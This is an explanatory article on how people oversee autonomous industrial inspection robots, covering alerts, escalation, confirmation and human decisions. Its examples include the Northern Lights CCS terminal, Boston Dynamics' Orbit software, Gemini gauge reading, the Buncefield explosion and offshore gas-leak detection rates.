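# Human oversight of autonomous inspection robots: alerts, escalation, confirmation and the decisions people keep

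## What inspection robots do and where people come in

An autonomous inspection robot is a machine that travels through an industrial site by itself, takes readings and pictures of the equipment, and sends them to the people who run or maintain the site. Some walk on four legs; others roll, fly or work under water. Companies use them in refineries, chemical and cement plants, power stations and offshore platforms, mainly to replace the rounds that a technician would otherwise walk with a portable gas detector. When a reading looks wrong, the software can send an alert, which is any message meant to get a person to look at something. Most of these robots cannot tighten a flange, shut down a pump or otherwise act on what they find. An alert is therefore useful only if a person reads it, works out whether the danger is real and chooses a response, and this work makes up most of the human oversight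 of inspection robots.

### A round at Northern Lights

The Northern Lights terminal at Øygarden, on the west coast of Norway, is a fairly pure example of this arrangement because hardly anyone is there. Ships bring in liquefied carbon dioxide from European factories, and the terminal pumps it through a pipeline into rock 2,600 metres below the seabed. The first injection was in August 2025, according to Northern Lights (2025), the joint venture of Equinor, Shell and TotalEnergies that owns the terminal. Equinor, the Norwegian energy company that operates the site, says it runs without staff for much of the time. The plan was to run it remotely from Equinor's Sture terminal, about 7 km away, according to Energy Connects' *ABB technology to be used in world's first open CO2 transport*.

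The terminal still has the same inspection requirements as a staffed plant. DeMarco (2026), in *Autonomous Monitoring Strengthens Environmental Oversight at Northern Lights CCS Facility*, points out that high concentrations of carbon dioxide endanger anyone who walks into them and that an unnoticed leak defeats the purpose of storing the gas. The robot supplements the terminal's fixed process-control and safety system, described in ABB's *Carbon Capture and Storage*, by taking readings where the plant has few or no instruments. According to ANYbotics' *ANYmal deployed at Northern Lights CCS Facility*, the control room is half an hour from the terminal. Operators therefore have to decide whether each doubtful reading is worth sending someone to check.

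The robot is an ANYmal D, a four-legged machine from the Swiss company ANYbotics, and the staff call it Roberta. Equinor began deploying it in November 2024. According to Offshore Technology, its equipment includes a camera with 20-times zoom for gauges and valve positions, a thermal camera for overheating parts, a gas sensor, an acoustic imager that locates leaks by their sound, and an ordinary microphone.

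A round is one complete pass along the inspection route. Planning software starts each round, either on a schedule or when an operator (the person who supervises the robot and receives its alerts) wants to check something. Northern Lights uses Flotilla, an open-source program that Equinor wrote to manage fleets of robots. The robot locates itself to within centimetres, without GPS or wall markers, by comparing measurements from its laser scanner and depth cameras with a three-dimensional map of the site.

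At each point on its route, the robot makes a check, which is a single reading or image that a person or software then judges normal or abnormal. A check may be a thermal image of a motor, a sound recording beside a pipe joint, a carbon dioxide measurement or a close-up of a gauge. The robot encrypts the results and uploads them to Flotilla. Equinor also feeds them into its digital twin, a computer model of the facility where an operator can view each result in context. An abnormal result should trigger an alert. After the round, the robot returns to its dock and recharges.

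In *Robotics in Practice*, Bailey quotes Arnt Erik Stene, a software engineer at Equinor, who says the robot Roberta makes about 180 checks a day. He stresses that it takes each photograph from the same position and angle as the day before, which a person with a camera would struggle to do 180 times. But the robot visits each point only now and then, so the article's phrase "continuous monitoring" describes the programme of rounds better than the checks on any single valve.

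Alerting is the least mature part of this deployment. ANYbotics' account, which predates the start of operations, lists automatic analysis and anomaly reporting as still in progress. An article by Bailey, ANYbotics' chief product officer, written about a year after the robot arrived, still describes reporting unusual activity as an objective of an evolving project. It also says the robot's training included simulated malfunctions because real incidents are rare. Northern Lights provides good evidence that a robot can walk the rounds, but much less about how well people handle its alerts.

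Elsewhere the technology has spread well beyond pilot projects. Offshore Engineer reported that, according to ANYbotics in October 2026, more than 50 customers in the power, metals and materials sectors were using the company's system for over 120,000 autonomous inspections a month. SAP, a business-software company that partners with ANYbotics, says more than 200 ANYmal robots are in productive use, and the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum* also gives a figure of 200.

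The vendor's figures are hard to reconcile. Across 200 robots, 120,000 inspections a month is about 20 a day per robot, but Roberta alone makes 180 a day. Either most robots work far less than Roberta does, or the company counts something larger than a single photograph or measurement as an inspection. The figures also don't show how many alerts people received or how many of those were real.

The Norwegian oil company Aker BP is trying out a robot from Taurob, a competitor of ANYbotics, on its unstaffed Fenris platform in the North Sea. Offshore's *Taurob robot begins trial run on North Sea Fenris platform* reports that one priority of the trial is to see how people, technology and work processes interact in practice. Inspenet's *Autonomous robot strengthens inspections on Yggdrasil offshore project* describes an earlier Taurob test in which Aker BP's operators scheduled the rounds from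 an onshore centre in Stavanger.

### From a reading to an action

Getting from a reading to a repair takes seven steps: measure, judge, alert, route, confirm, decide and act. Suppose Roberta's gas sensor measures more carbon dioxide than usual as the robot passes a pump. Software then judges the reading, for instance by comparing it with a fixed limit or with earlier readings at the same spot. If the software considers the reading abnormal, the system issues an alert and routes it to someone, perhaps a control room operator or an engineer responsible for the pump.

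The software has found an anomaly, a reading that differs from what people expect at that point, but nobody yet knows whether anything is wrong. A hazard is a real condition that can harm people, plant or the environment, and many anomalies are not hazards. For example, exhaust from a delivery truck would also raise the carbon dioxide reading. In the confirmation step, a person uses evidence to judge whether the alert corresponds to a hazard. The evidence might be a second measurement, a camera image, the pressure in the pipe or a report from a colleague at the spot.

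Deciding what to do is separate from confirming the problem. An operator who is certain that the pump is leaking must still choose whether to stop it, send a technician, keep everyone away or order another reading in an hour. A sensible operator may also clear the area before confirming the leak. Someone acts only after the decision is made, usually a field responder, the person who goes to the site to check or repair the equipment.

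Good data from the early steps can make the later ones much easier. Nicole Zingg of ANYbotics told SAP about an offshore wind customer that had sent nobody to a remote platform for months. When a visit became necessary, the robot's inspections had already shown what was wrong, which expert to send and what equipment to bring. The customer is anonymous and the story comes from the vendor, but the mechanism is plausible enough, since a wasted trip offshore is expensive.

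Software now connects several of these steps. ANYbotics' platform can send findings to a plant's maintenance system, where they become work orders. Through the link with SAP's software, a planner can also send a work order to the robot, just as they would to a technician, and the robot reports its results in the same system. An alert may therefore lead to another check by the same robot. A few companies want robots to do physical work as well as inspect. Zawya's *ADNOC deploys industry-first heavy-duty robot to strengthen safety, reliability* describes a planned machine that would turn valves.

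### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a *human in the loop* if it cannot take a given action until a person approves it, and a *human on the loop* if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. These terms apply to individual actions, and a robot performs or prompts many actions in one round, so a single robot can easily fall under both.

Roberta walks its route without needing approval at each corner, while operators can observe and control it from their phones, so they are on the loop for its movement. If the carbon dioxide alert led the software to propose a work order for the pump, and a maintenance planner had to approve the order before it went ahead, the planner would be in the loop for that action. When the software classifies a check as normal and files it, there may be no person in either position, because nobody has to look at the image.

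Who controls the robot can also change during a round. ANYbotics describes a test on Aker BP's Valhall platform that included interrupting an autonomous mission, handing control of the robot to staff on land so they could investigate something remotely, and then resuming the inspection.

Vendors use these terms more loosely. SAP's article says that humans remain "firmly in the loop" because each deployment includes extensive testing, a field engineer on site and training for the customer's staff. These measures are useful, but none of them requires the robot to wait for a person's approval. A claim that a human is in the loop means little unless the reader knows which action the human must approve. The same article says that ANYmal stays fully autonomous even without a network connection. Without that connection, a remote operator can neither watch the robot nor stop it, and so is not on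 the loop either.

### Four stages of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) aimed to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic.

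The paper uses a ten-level scale for the decision stage, and two neighbouring levels correspond closely to the phrases above. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is a human in the loop. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time, which is one version of a human on the loop. If the person is away from the desk, the computer therefore does nothing at level five but acts at level six.

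The seven steps map onto the four stages roughly as follows.

| Step | Stage | Usual arrangement with an inspection robot |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Acquiring information | Automatic; an operator can interrupt the round |
| Judge | Analysing information | Automatic, or a person reviews the images |
| Alert | Analysing information | Automatic |
| Route | Deciding (whom to tell) | Automatic, under rules that people wrote |
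| Confirm | Acquiring and analysing information again | A person, often with more data from the robot |
| Decide | Deciding | A person |
| Act | Acting | A person, or a machine after a person's approval |

Inspection robots automate much of the first two stages and little of the last two. Confirmation is an exception to this pattern because it sends the task back to the beginning, where a person gathers and weighs evidence about something the software has already analysed. That person already knows the software's verdict, which can help or mislead them.

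Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Roberta's operators no longer walk past the pumps, but their new work includes planning missions, reading results and judging from a distance whether a number means trouble. Researchers dispute how well the four-stage model predicts people's behaviour in such jobs. Replying to a critique by the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match what happens in real ones. It is safer to use the four stages to describe who does what than to predict how well a control-room team will perform.

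### Watching the robot and judging its findings

People oversee both an inspection robot's movement and its findings, though accounts of the technology often fail to distinguish the two. Overseeing movement means checking whether the robot is where it should be, whether its battery will last and whether it is about to fall or get in someone's way. Overseeing findings means judging whether the readings point to a hazard and deciding what to do if they do. Moneycab's *ANYbotics beginnt Auslieferung von ANYmal X*, which carries the company's announcement of its robot for explosive atmospheres, assigns these jobs to different teams. Operations teams plan missions and follow each robot's status, battery and position by live video. Reliability teams, the engineers who look after the equipment's condition, review inspection results and receive notifications of anomalies.

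An accident at Northern Lights belongs to the first category. Magnus Rørvik Brandtzæg of Equinor told Offshore Technology that the robot Roberta once tripped and fell into a ditch. Staff had cordoned off the ditch, but nobody had yet entered it into the robot's mission. Better leak detection would not have prevented the fall. An operator who follows the live video and never lets the robot stumble may still have no idea whether a faint hiss on the acoustic imager matters.

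Supervising the robots' movement and interpreting their readings still depend on each other. According to the announcement, operations teams watch the fleet so that the robots deliver the right readings from the right equipment at the right frequency. A robot stuck in a ditch can't do this, and if nobody notices the missing checks, the engineer who waits for anomaly notices receives none, just as on a day when every pump is sound. Movement is easier to supervise because anyone who looks at the video can see that a robot has fallen. The meaning of a carbon dioxide reading somewhat above yesterday's is much less obvious, and the person who has to interpret it may be half an hour away.

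## How a robot turns a reading into an alert

A rise in carbon dioxide since yesterday triggers an alert only if it breaks a rule someone set beforehand. The simplest rules compare one number with a limit. The most elaborate ones give a photograph to an AI model and raise an alert if the model returns a particular answer. Rules that use a model cover many more kinds of problems, but when one goes wrong, it is much harder for the operator to find out why.

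A well-documented example is Orbit, the software that the American company Boston Dynamics sells for managing Spot, its four-legged robot. Orbit schedules Spot's rounds and stores the results, and recent releases have added more and more ways of detecting trouble. The main methods, roughly from simple to complex, are these:

| Method | Input | Rule | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
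| Fixed limit | One number, such as a temperature | Alert if the number passes a limit that a person chose | Normal or abnormal | A fault that stays within the limit |
| Limit from past readings | One number and its history | Alert if the number is unusually far from its average | Normal or abnormal | A history that already contains the fault |
| Change detection | A sound recording or image, and earlier ones | Alert if the new one differs enough | A change at a known place | A harmless change, such as a pump that is off |
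| Gauge reading | A photograph of a dial | Turn the needle's position into a number, then apply a limit | A number with a unit | A plausible but wrong number |
| Question to a vision-language model | A photograph and a question in words | Alert on a chosen answer | Yes or no, a number, a percentage or text | A wrong answer, or a right answer to a badly chosen question |
| Scanning along the route | Panoramic images from the whole round | Alert if the model finds a condition on its list | An image of the condition | A condition missing from the list |

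### Limits on a single number

Boston Dynamics' *Thermal Sensing & Inspection Solutions* describes the manual version, in which a user marks an area of interest in a thermal image, such as a motor housing, and sets an alarm threshold for it. If the threshold is 80 °C, a reading of 81 °C raises an alert and a reading of 79 °C does not. An advantage of this method is that anyone can work out afterwards why an alert did or didn't appear.

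A single temperature limit can't account for different circumstances. A motor that normally runs at 50 °C can heat up by 25 degrees without raising an alert, while a healthy motor under heavy load on a hot day may exceed the limit. Comparing similar machines partly solves this. According to Power Transmission Engineering's *Autonomous Inspection*, Spot's users can also set alerts on the temperature difference between two pieces of equipment. Two identical pumps side by side are exposed to the same weather, so the difference between their temperatures is more informative than either temperature alone. But the comparison requires both pumps to be running at a similar load, and it doesn't detect wear that progresses at the same rate in both.

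An alert can arrive late even when the rule behind it is correct. *Thermal*, from the drone software company FlytBase, describes a set-up in which the drone takes pictures whenever the temperature leaves the range the user defined, but the user receives an email about them only after the flight. That delay is fine for a slowly wearing bearing but much less so for a fire.

Setting a sensible limit for each motor also takes someone who knows the motors, and a large plant may have hundreds. Release 5.0 of Orbit therefore introduced automatic thermal thresholds. The software runs a statistical analysis over several readings and sets the minimum and maximum itself, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot unlocks more insights about overall site health with new AI-based inspections*. The company doesn't give its formula there, but the textbook version is:

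upper limit = m + k × s

lower limit = m − k × s

Here *m* is the mean of the past readings, *s* is their standard deviation (how widely they scatter around the mean), and *k* is a number the designer chooses, often 3. If healthy readings follow a bell curve, about 1 in 22 falls outside the limits at *k* = 2 and about 1 in 370 at *k* = 3. With a smaller *k*, the robot detects smaller faults but raises more false alerts (alerts with no hazard behind them).

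Suppose the first five readings of a motor are 59, 60, 61, 62 and 63 °C. The mean is 61, the standard deviation is about 1.6, and with k = 3 the upper limit is about 66 °C. Now suppose a bearing starts to fail while the software is still collecting its baseline, and the readings are 60, 61, 62, 78 and 80 °C. The two hot readings raise the mean to about 68 and the standard deviation to almost 10, which puts the upper limit at about 98 °C. The bearing can now get much worse before anyone receives an alert.

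If a fault is present throughout the baseline period, the software treats it as normal. For example, a motor that overheats at 79 to 83 °C during that period gets limits of about 76 and 86 °C. When somebody repairs the motor and its temperature drops to 61 °C, the software raises an alert because the reading is below the lower limit.

Automatic thresholds reduce the reliance on experts less than Boston Dynamics suggests, because someone competent still has to establish that the equipment was healthy while the software collected its baseline. Someone also has to decide whether the software should keep adding new readings to that baseline. If it does, a fault that develops slowly enough raises the limit as it grows. If the baseline stays fixed, one collected in winter may produce a run of false alerts in July.

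### Changes in sound and pictures

A failing machine may sound wrong long before any single reading is abnormal. Boston Dynamics' *A New Perspective for Facilities Inspection* describes the change detection for sound that was added in release 5.1 of Orbit. Spot's acoustic imager combines the signals from many microphones to pick out the sound from one direction. An algorithm compares each new recording of a machine with recordings of its normal state and flags the differences. The user sees the result as a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is over time. A worn bearing might show up as a new band at a pitch that used to be quiet.

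A pump sounds very different when it is off, which complicates acoustic alerts. In *Beyond the Routine*, Boston Dynamics' webinar about the release, a product manager explains that acoustic specialists can tune the charts to ignore the times when a pump is off. The quality of the alerts therefore depends on how well the specialist knows the plant, because excluding the wrong hours can hide real faults. Even a well-tuned detector establishes only that something has changed, and a new bearing and a failing one may both make a pump sound different from last month.

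Change detection on images follows the same principle, comparing today's photograph of a valve with an earlier one. It depends on repeatable photographs like Roberta's. Boston Dynamics says that when people take the pictures, small differences in position and angle add up until the history is of little use. The claim helps the company sell robots, but it is sound, because if the camera moves by half a metre, every edge in the picture moves too, and a simple comparison finds changes everywhere. Returning to the same spot doesn't prevent differences caused by shadows, rain or a van parked behind the valve.

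### Reading gauges

Plants contain many dials that have no electronic output, so a person or a robot has to go and look at them. To read one from a photograph, software finds the dial, the needle and the two ends of the scale, measures the needle's angle and converts it into a value:

reading = lowest value + (needle angle ÷ full angle of the scale) × (highest value − lowest value)

On a dial that runs from 0 to 10 bar over 270 degrees, a needle 189 degrees from zero gives 7 bar. An error of 5 degrees shifts the result by about 0.2 bar, which matters only near a limit. Reading the wrong scale causes a larger error. Some dials have a second scale in pounds per square inch, on which 7 bar is roughly 100. The number is then compared with a fixed or learned limit like any other reading, and the number alone doesn't show whether the software read the dial correctly.

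In April 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model that interprets what a robot's cameras record and plans the robot's tasks. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, explain that the idea of having the model read instruments came from working with Boston Dynamics. To read a gauge, the model first zooms in on the details. It then marks points on the image, runs a short program to calculate proportions and intervals, and uses its general knowledge to interpret the result.

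The laboratory's tests gave the following success rates for instrument reading:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model | 67% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 86% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 with zooming and code execution | 93% |

The figure on Google DeepMind's own page is 93%, though some press reports give a higher one, such as the 98% in RBC-Ukraine's *Робопес Spot тепер бачить усе*.

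These are the developer's own tests, and Graesser and Xu don't report how many instruments they used or how close a reading had to be to count as a success. The improvement over version 1.5 is so large that it is probably real, but nobody could calculate a working site's false-alert rate from these figures. Suppose a robot reads 100 gauges and gets 7 wrong. If the 7 wrong readings all fall inside the normal range, the operator receives no false alerts, but any of those gauges that is really over its limit goes unreported. If they all fall outside the range, the operator may receive 7 false alerts in one round. How many fall inside or outside depends on the site's gauges and limits, and so does the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be real hazards.

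Google released the next version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on 30 July 2026. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that it reads a wider range of instruments, including linear scales, rulers, liquid thermometers and digital displays, and that Google tested it on ten types. The earlier announcement had already claimed digital displays for version 1.6. The larger change is that the new model can check raw video, rather than still images, for a task going wrong partway through, for instance when something spills or slips.

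The model's video results are uneven. It identified when an event happened with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It placed frames in the correct one of five stages of a task's progress 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Both tests measure a robot's progress on a job such as tightening a light bulb, and Google's demonstration with Spot shows the robot fetching a snack, so these results are only loosely relevant to inspection. Still, a model that can follow video might catch a drip or an occasional puff of steam that is easy to miss in a single photograph.

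### Asking a question about a picture

A vision-language model is an AI model that answers questions about an image or video in words. Orbit began using one on inspection photographs in release 5.0. For example, Spot photographs a wall bracket, and Orbit sends the picture to the model and asks whether a fire extinguisher is there. A "no" can raise an alert. Boston Dynamics lists four kinds of answer: yes or no, a number, a percentage, or a description. The method is flexible because nobody has to build a separate detector for each object. In the webinar, the presenters mention customers who check for open doors, misplaced fire extinguishers, and debris ranging from sunflower seeds to piles of rock.

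The wording of the question becomes part of the detection rule. If the question is whether there is a fire extinguisher, "yes" is correct even if the extinguisher is empty or behind a stack of pallets. A question about whether the floor is clean doesn't define how much dust is acceptable, so that is left to the model. A maintenance planner who would think carefully before setting a temperature limit may type a question like this in ten seconds.

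Release 5.1 added AIVI-Learning, a set of larger models that Boston Dynamics runs on its own servers and can replace without customers updating Orbit. On 8 April 2026, the company moved all AIVI-Learning customers to models from Google's Gemini family, including Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Boston Dynamics announced that the service could now read gauges, detect puddles and measure the level in sight glasses, the small windows that show how much oil or other liquid is in a machine. The service also began to display the model's reasoning alongside its answer.

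The company advertises that accuracy improves automatically as it updates the models. That may well be true on average, but each update makes a customer's own testing out of date. Suppose a plant tested a question about open doors on 200 photographs in March and found five mistakes. By mid-April, that result described a model the plant no longer used. The new model might make two mistakes or ten, because accuracy can improve across all customers and still fall on one badly lit door. A plant that depends on such a check should keep its test photographs and run them again after each update.

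Boston Dynamics is more cautious in its contract than in its marketing. Under its *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), anyone who buys AI visual inspection acknowledges that the software uses a vision-language model and that its output may be wrong and "should be independently verified" before anyone makes decisions based on it. The seller therefore expects the buyer to have a person confirm the output, and a buyer who skips this step has little ground for complaint. The clause doesn't define independent verification, but asking the same model the same question about the same photograph presumably isn't enough.

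### Scanning the whole route

All the methods described so far require someone to choose in advance where the robot will inspect. A puddle ten metres from the nearest inspection point produces no alert, because the robot takes no reading there. The webinar presenters describe a move from discrete inspections, where the customer has to know where to look, towards continuous inspection along the route.

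Orbit's Site View already stores 360-degree images from Spot's rounds so that people can look around the site from their desks. In its April announcement, Boston Dynamics said that its next launch would apply AI to these images and that Orbit would alert users to puddles, unauthorised people and a growing number of types of equipment. Release 5.2, planned for autumn 2026, includes this kind of scanning, called Site Scans, and inspection of video. *From AI Insights to Autonomous Action with Spot and Orbit 5.2* (2026), Boston Dynamics' page for the launch webinar, mainly covers what happens after a finding, such as automated work orders and sending Spot where it is needed, and gives no detection rates.

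Scanning of this kind can find hazards in places the user didn't predict, but it is much more limited in the types of hazard it can find. For it to detect water beside pump 14, someone must still have put puddles on the list. A panorama also takes in much more than a close-up of one valve, so it contains more that could set off a false alert.

Security patrols, which arrived in release 5.1, already use a narrow version of this idea. Boston Dynamics says that when Spot detects a person during a patrol, it pauses, switches on its lights, takes ordinary, panoramic and thermal images, sends an alert and carries on. The customer chooses the hours and areas, which largely determine whether a person's presence triggers an alert. If patrols run only at night, an employee in the corridor at 3 p.m. doesn't trigger one, but anyone detected there at 3 a.m. does, including a contractor who came in to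 fix the boiler.

### When the observation itself fails

Before anyone can trust a normal result, the system has to establish that the robot properly observed its target. Software may still return a number for a gauge needle half hidden behind a pipe. The product managers in the webinar describe a cement works where dust covers everything and visibility is low, and they list wiping the lens and checking the cameras as routine maintenance for Spot. A check therefore has at least three possible results (normal, abnormal and not properly observed), and software that allows only the first two will record some equipment as normal on the basis of bad photographs.

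Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, built a detector for this problem. The researchers work at Stanford University and Field AI, a company whose software runs on Spot at construction sites, as Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* describes. Their detector doesn't read the gauge. It sorts short videos of gauges into three groups:

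- A *success* is a video in which the camera has a clear, centred view of the gauge.
- A *known failure* is one of the familiar ways to get a wrong reading, such as a partly hidden needle, a very oblique angle or a gauge outside the picture.
- An *anomaly* is an unfamiliar problem that prevents a reading, such as glare, shadow or blur. The word here refers to the view and not to the condition of the plant.

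The method uses two world models, which are programs that predict the next frame of a video from the current one. One was trained on videos of successes and the other on videos of known failures. Each predicts well only on the kind of video it was trained on, so a large prediction error means that the video is of a different kind. The method classifies a video as a success if only the failure model's error is high, as a known failure if only the success model's error is high, and as an anomaly if both are high.

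The team used conformal prediction to define "high". They ran each model on a separate set of calibration videos of its own kind, recorded the worst error in each video, and set the threshold so that a chosen share of those videos, such as 90%, stayed below it. The technique can guarantee an error rate only if new videos resemble the calibration videos. Ho and colleagues don't claim that guarantee, because lighting, hardware and people's behaviour change on a real site.

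The videos averaged 10 seconds and came from one office and one industrial site over a month in the summer of 2025. The paper gives a total of 290, though the sets it lists add up to 257. Only 14 successes and 14 failures went into training. The team tried several ways of measuring the error, and the most reliable one compared compressed versions of the predicted and actual frames. It gave these results on the test videos (the counts follow from the paper's percentages):

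| Threshold | Successes recognised | Known failures recognised | Anomalies recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41 of 45 | 34 of 37 | 48 of 53 |
| 95% | 34 of 45 | 33 of 37 | 41 of 53 |
| 100% | 4 of 45 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 53 |

The collapse at 100% happens because almost no video exceeds either threshold at that setting, and the rule has no label for a video that both models predict well. The paper's claim of over 90% accuracy comes from the first row. That is a good result for so little training data, but the team picked the threshold and the error measure after comparing results on these same test videos, so accuracy would probably be lower at a new site.

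Ho and colleagues are inconsistent about which mistake matters more. When describing their method, they treat avoiding false positives as the priority for safe deployment, but when discussing their results, they prefer false positives to false negatives. The second position seems right for gauge inspection, because rejecting a good view means taking another photograph, while accepting a bad one can put a wrong pressure into the plant's records.

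The paper also reports that the detector was faster than a human observer, by about 2 to 3.5 seconds on average with the same error measure. That comparison used the 95% threshold, at which the detector recognised only about three quarters of the successes and anomalies. The detector lost this lead when the team tried the system on a real Spot in an office. Each classification took about three minutes, mostly from network delay, because the models ran on an external computer. The team expects the software is small enough to run on the robot, but had not yet run it there.

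The office trial shows why separating known failures from anomalies is useful. After a known failure, the system noted the gauge so that Spot could return to it after surveying the others. When the system classed a distant, blurry view as an anomaly, it zoomed the camera in and tried again. Neither response needed a person. But another attempt can also fail, and every attempt will fail if a pipe permanently blocks the view. The operator then needs an alert that the robot could not read the gauge, even though there is no sign of a fault in the equipment.

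## Hazards that a robot patrol does not report

If a patrol produces no alerts, the plant may be sound, or the robot may have missed a hazard. The hazard may have arisen between rounds or been out of the robot's view. The robot may also have had no working sensor to detect it, or the software may have had no rule for it.

The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, on 11 December 2005 is an example of how people come to rely on an empty list of alerts. The depot had no robot, but its control room supervisor was in much the same position as someone waiting for a robot's alerts. The official account is the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, from Britain's two regulators of major accident hazards, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency. A tank was filling with petrol overnight when its level gauge stuck at 03:05. All three of the gauge's alarms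 depended on that reading, so none could sound. Control room staff were used to working to alarms, and the supervisor didn't realise that the tank was about to overfill. A separate switch should have stopped the filling and sounded a final alarm, but it was out of action too. Petrol began to overflow at 05:37, and the vapour exploded almost immediately after someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, injuring more than 40 people.

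### How long a hazard can wait

Even a perfect detector finds nothing until the robot gets there. Assume that a robot returns to the same point every *T* hours, that a hazard starts at a random moment and then persists, and that each visit detects it with probability *p*, independently of the other visits. On average, the next visit comes *T*/2 hours after the hazard starts. Detection takes 1/*p* visits on average, so there are 1/*p* − 1 failed visits before the successful one, and each adds *T* hours:

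mean delay = T/2 + T × (1/p − 1) = T × (1/p − 1/2)

| Time between visits | p = 0.95 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 6 hours | 3.3 hours | 7 hours | 17 hours |
| 24 hours | 13 hours | 28 hours | 68 hours |

With six-hour rounds, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.95 cuts the mean delay from 7 hours to 3.3. Sending the robot twice as often with *p* still at 0.6 cuts it to 3.5, and may well be easier than improving the detector. *T* is the time between visits to one point, so the total number of checks a robot makes doesn't determine the delay. Roberta's 180 checks a day could be 180 points visited once each or 45 points visited four times each.

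These delays are shorter than those of an occasional specialist survey. ANYbotics argues on its product page for the explosion-protected robot *ANYmal X* that leaks and overheating can develop between infrequent thermal and acoustic surveys. A specialist who visits every 90 days and never misses a fault would find it after 45 days on average. A robot that visits daily and detects only 60% of faults per visit would take an average of 28 hours.

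The formula's weakest assumption is that visits are independent. If they were, the robot would miss a hazard on three visits in a row only about 6% of the time at *p* = 0.6. But a pipe that hides a leak on the first visit will hide it on the next two as well. A robot that always finds the same 60% of hazards and never finds the other 40% has the same average *p*, but repeated visits would never reveal that 40%. There may also be a delay after detection, because ANYmal X can upload readings taken offline only when its connection returns.

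Some hazards are over, or have turned into accidents, before the robot comes round. If a hazard lasts *d* hours, and *d* is shorter than *T*, the chance that the robot detects it is:

chance of detection = p × d/T

At Buncefield, 24 minutes passed between the overflow and the fire alarm. A robot that passed every six hours, with a 95% chance of detecting the petrol on each pass, would have had about a 6% chance of detecting it in that time. With hourly passes, the chance would have been 38%. A patrol is therefore a poor defence against anything that becomes dangerous within minutes, but quite a good one against a bearing that wears out over weeks.

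### How many gas leaks fixed detectors find

Fixed gas detectors sample the air continuously, so they don't have to wait for a round. They still miss about half of the gas releases on British offshore platforms. Hilditch and McNay, in *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates*, analysed HSE's records from 1992 to 2015 and found these results:

| Size of release | Recorded releases | Detected by the fixed system |
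|---|---|---|
| Major | 152 | 63.8% |
| Significant | 1,409 | 54.6% |
| Minor | 1,058 | 45.5% |
| All | 2,619 | 51.5% |

HSE gives somewhat higher figures elsewhere, about 60% in *Fire and Gas Detection* and 65% in *Acoustic leak detection*. All of these percentages probably overstate the detectors' performance, because a leak that nobody noticed can't appear in the records.

A fixed detector works only if enough gas reaches it, and wind can dilute a plume or carry it elsewhere. Hilditch and McNay found little support for the common industry view that the poor results are due to small leaks, which the detectors aren't meant to catch. The detection rate rises only to 55.5% when minor leaks are left out. They suspect that detector placement matters more. A traditional design places detectors 5 metres apart so that they catch a gas cloud before it is big enough for a damaging explosion. In experiments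 with simulated leaks, this layout detected 62 of 64 releases, or 97%. But Hilditch and McNay examined 27 real layouts from 18 platforms and found that only 12 followed the design, and only 5 of those covered at least 80% of the area.

A robot can take its sensor close to a flange that no fixed detector covers, so it could find some of the leaks that the fixed system misses. In HSE's records, however, the vast majority of undetected significant leaks lasted between 1 and 90 minutes. On six-hour rounds with *p* = 0.95, a robot would detect a 90-minute leak 24% of the time and a 10-minute leak less than 3% of the time. This comparison is rough, because Hilditch and McNay warn that the data look unnatural when plotted and that reporting practices may have distorted them. It suggests that robot patrols add most where leaks are slow and persistent, and that they can't replace fixed detectors.

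### Off the route or out of view

Plants are hard for robots to cover because they were designed for human workers. Hara, Sakurai and Tanigawa (2025), in *Utilization of Robots for Autonomous Inspection in Offshore Unmanned Facilities*, describe narrow passages, steep stairs, and instruments placed to suit a person's height and reach. Offshore platforms are harder still because tightly packed pipes can block a sensor's view. Explosion-protection rules also exclude some equipment, such as high-powered lasers. All three work for Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems that wants to sell robot software, yet they consider it difficult for robots to replace human inspectors across a whole facility.

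Yokogawa's trial for offshore use took place on land, at a company factory in Komagane that the team had set up to resemble a platform. The robot, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' EX ROVR, is explosion-protected and can climb stairs. It photographed valves and gauges, measured gas, and recorded sound and heat. An obstacle on a landing and a narrow stretch of passageway would have stopped it, so the team installed a wooden base for it to drive over. Backlight and rain made some of the pictures worse.

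The robot passed the trial by collecting the specified data at every inspection point. That is a sensible test of whether it can complete a round, but the robot didn't have to find any faults to pass. A long cold spell on a real platform might also prevent rounds altogether. Hara and colleagues expect temperatures there of −25 to 50 °C, but the specifications they list for the robot cover only 0 to 40 °C.

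Other robots may need fewer changes to the plant. Offshore Engineer reports that ANYbotics designed the legged robot ANYmal X to handle steep stairs and narrow walkways without changes to the site. But legs don't help a camera see behind a pipe or make every area safe to enter.

ANYmal X's certificate covers Zones 1 and 2, where explosive gas is likely to occur in normal operation or may occur occasionally. ANYbotics excludes three kinds of area:

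- Zone 0, where explosive gas is present continuously or for long periods
- areas with explosive dust, which can occur in grain stores and some chemical plants
- areas with gases in group IIC, such as hydrogen and acetylene, which ignite especially easily

These limits apply to one product, but the EX ROVR's certification includes hydrogen. A buyer has to compare the certificate with the plant's map of hazardous areas. If the hydrogen compressor is off limits to the robot, a report that it found nothing wrong does not cover the compressor, and the operator's screen should make that obvious.

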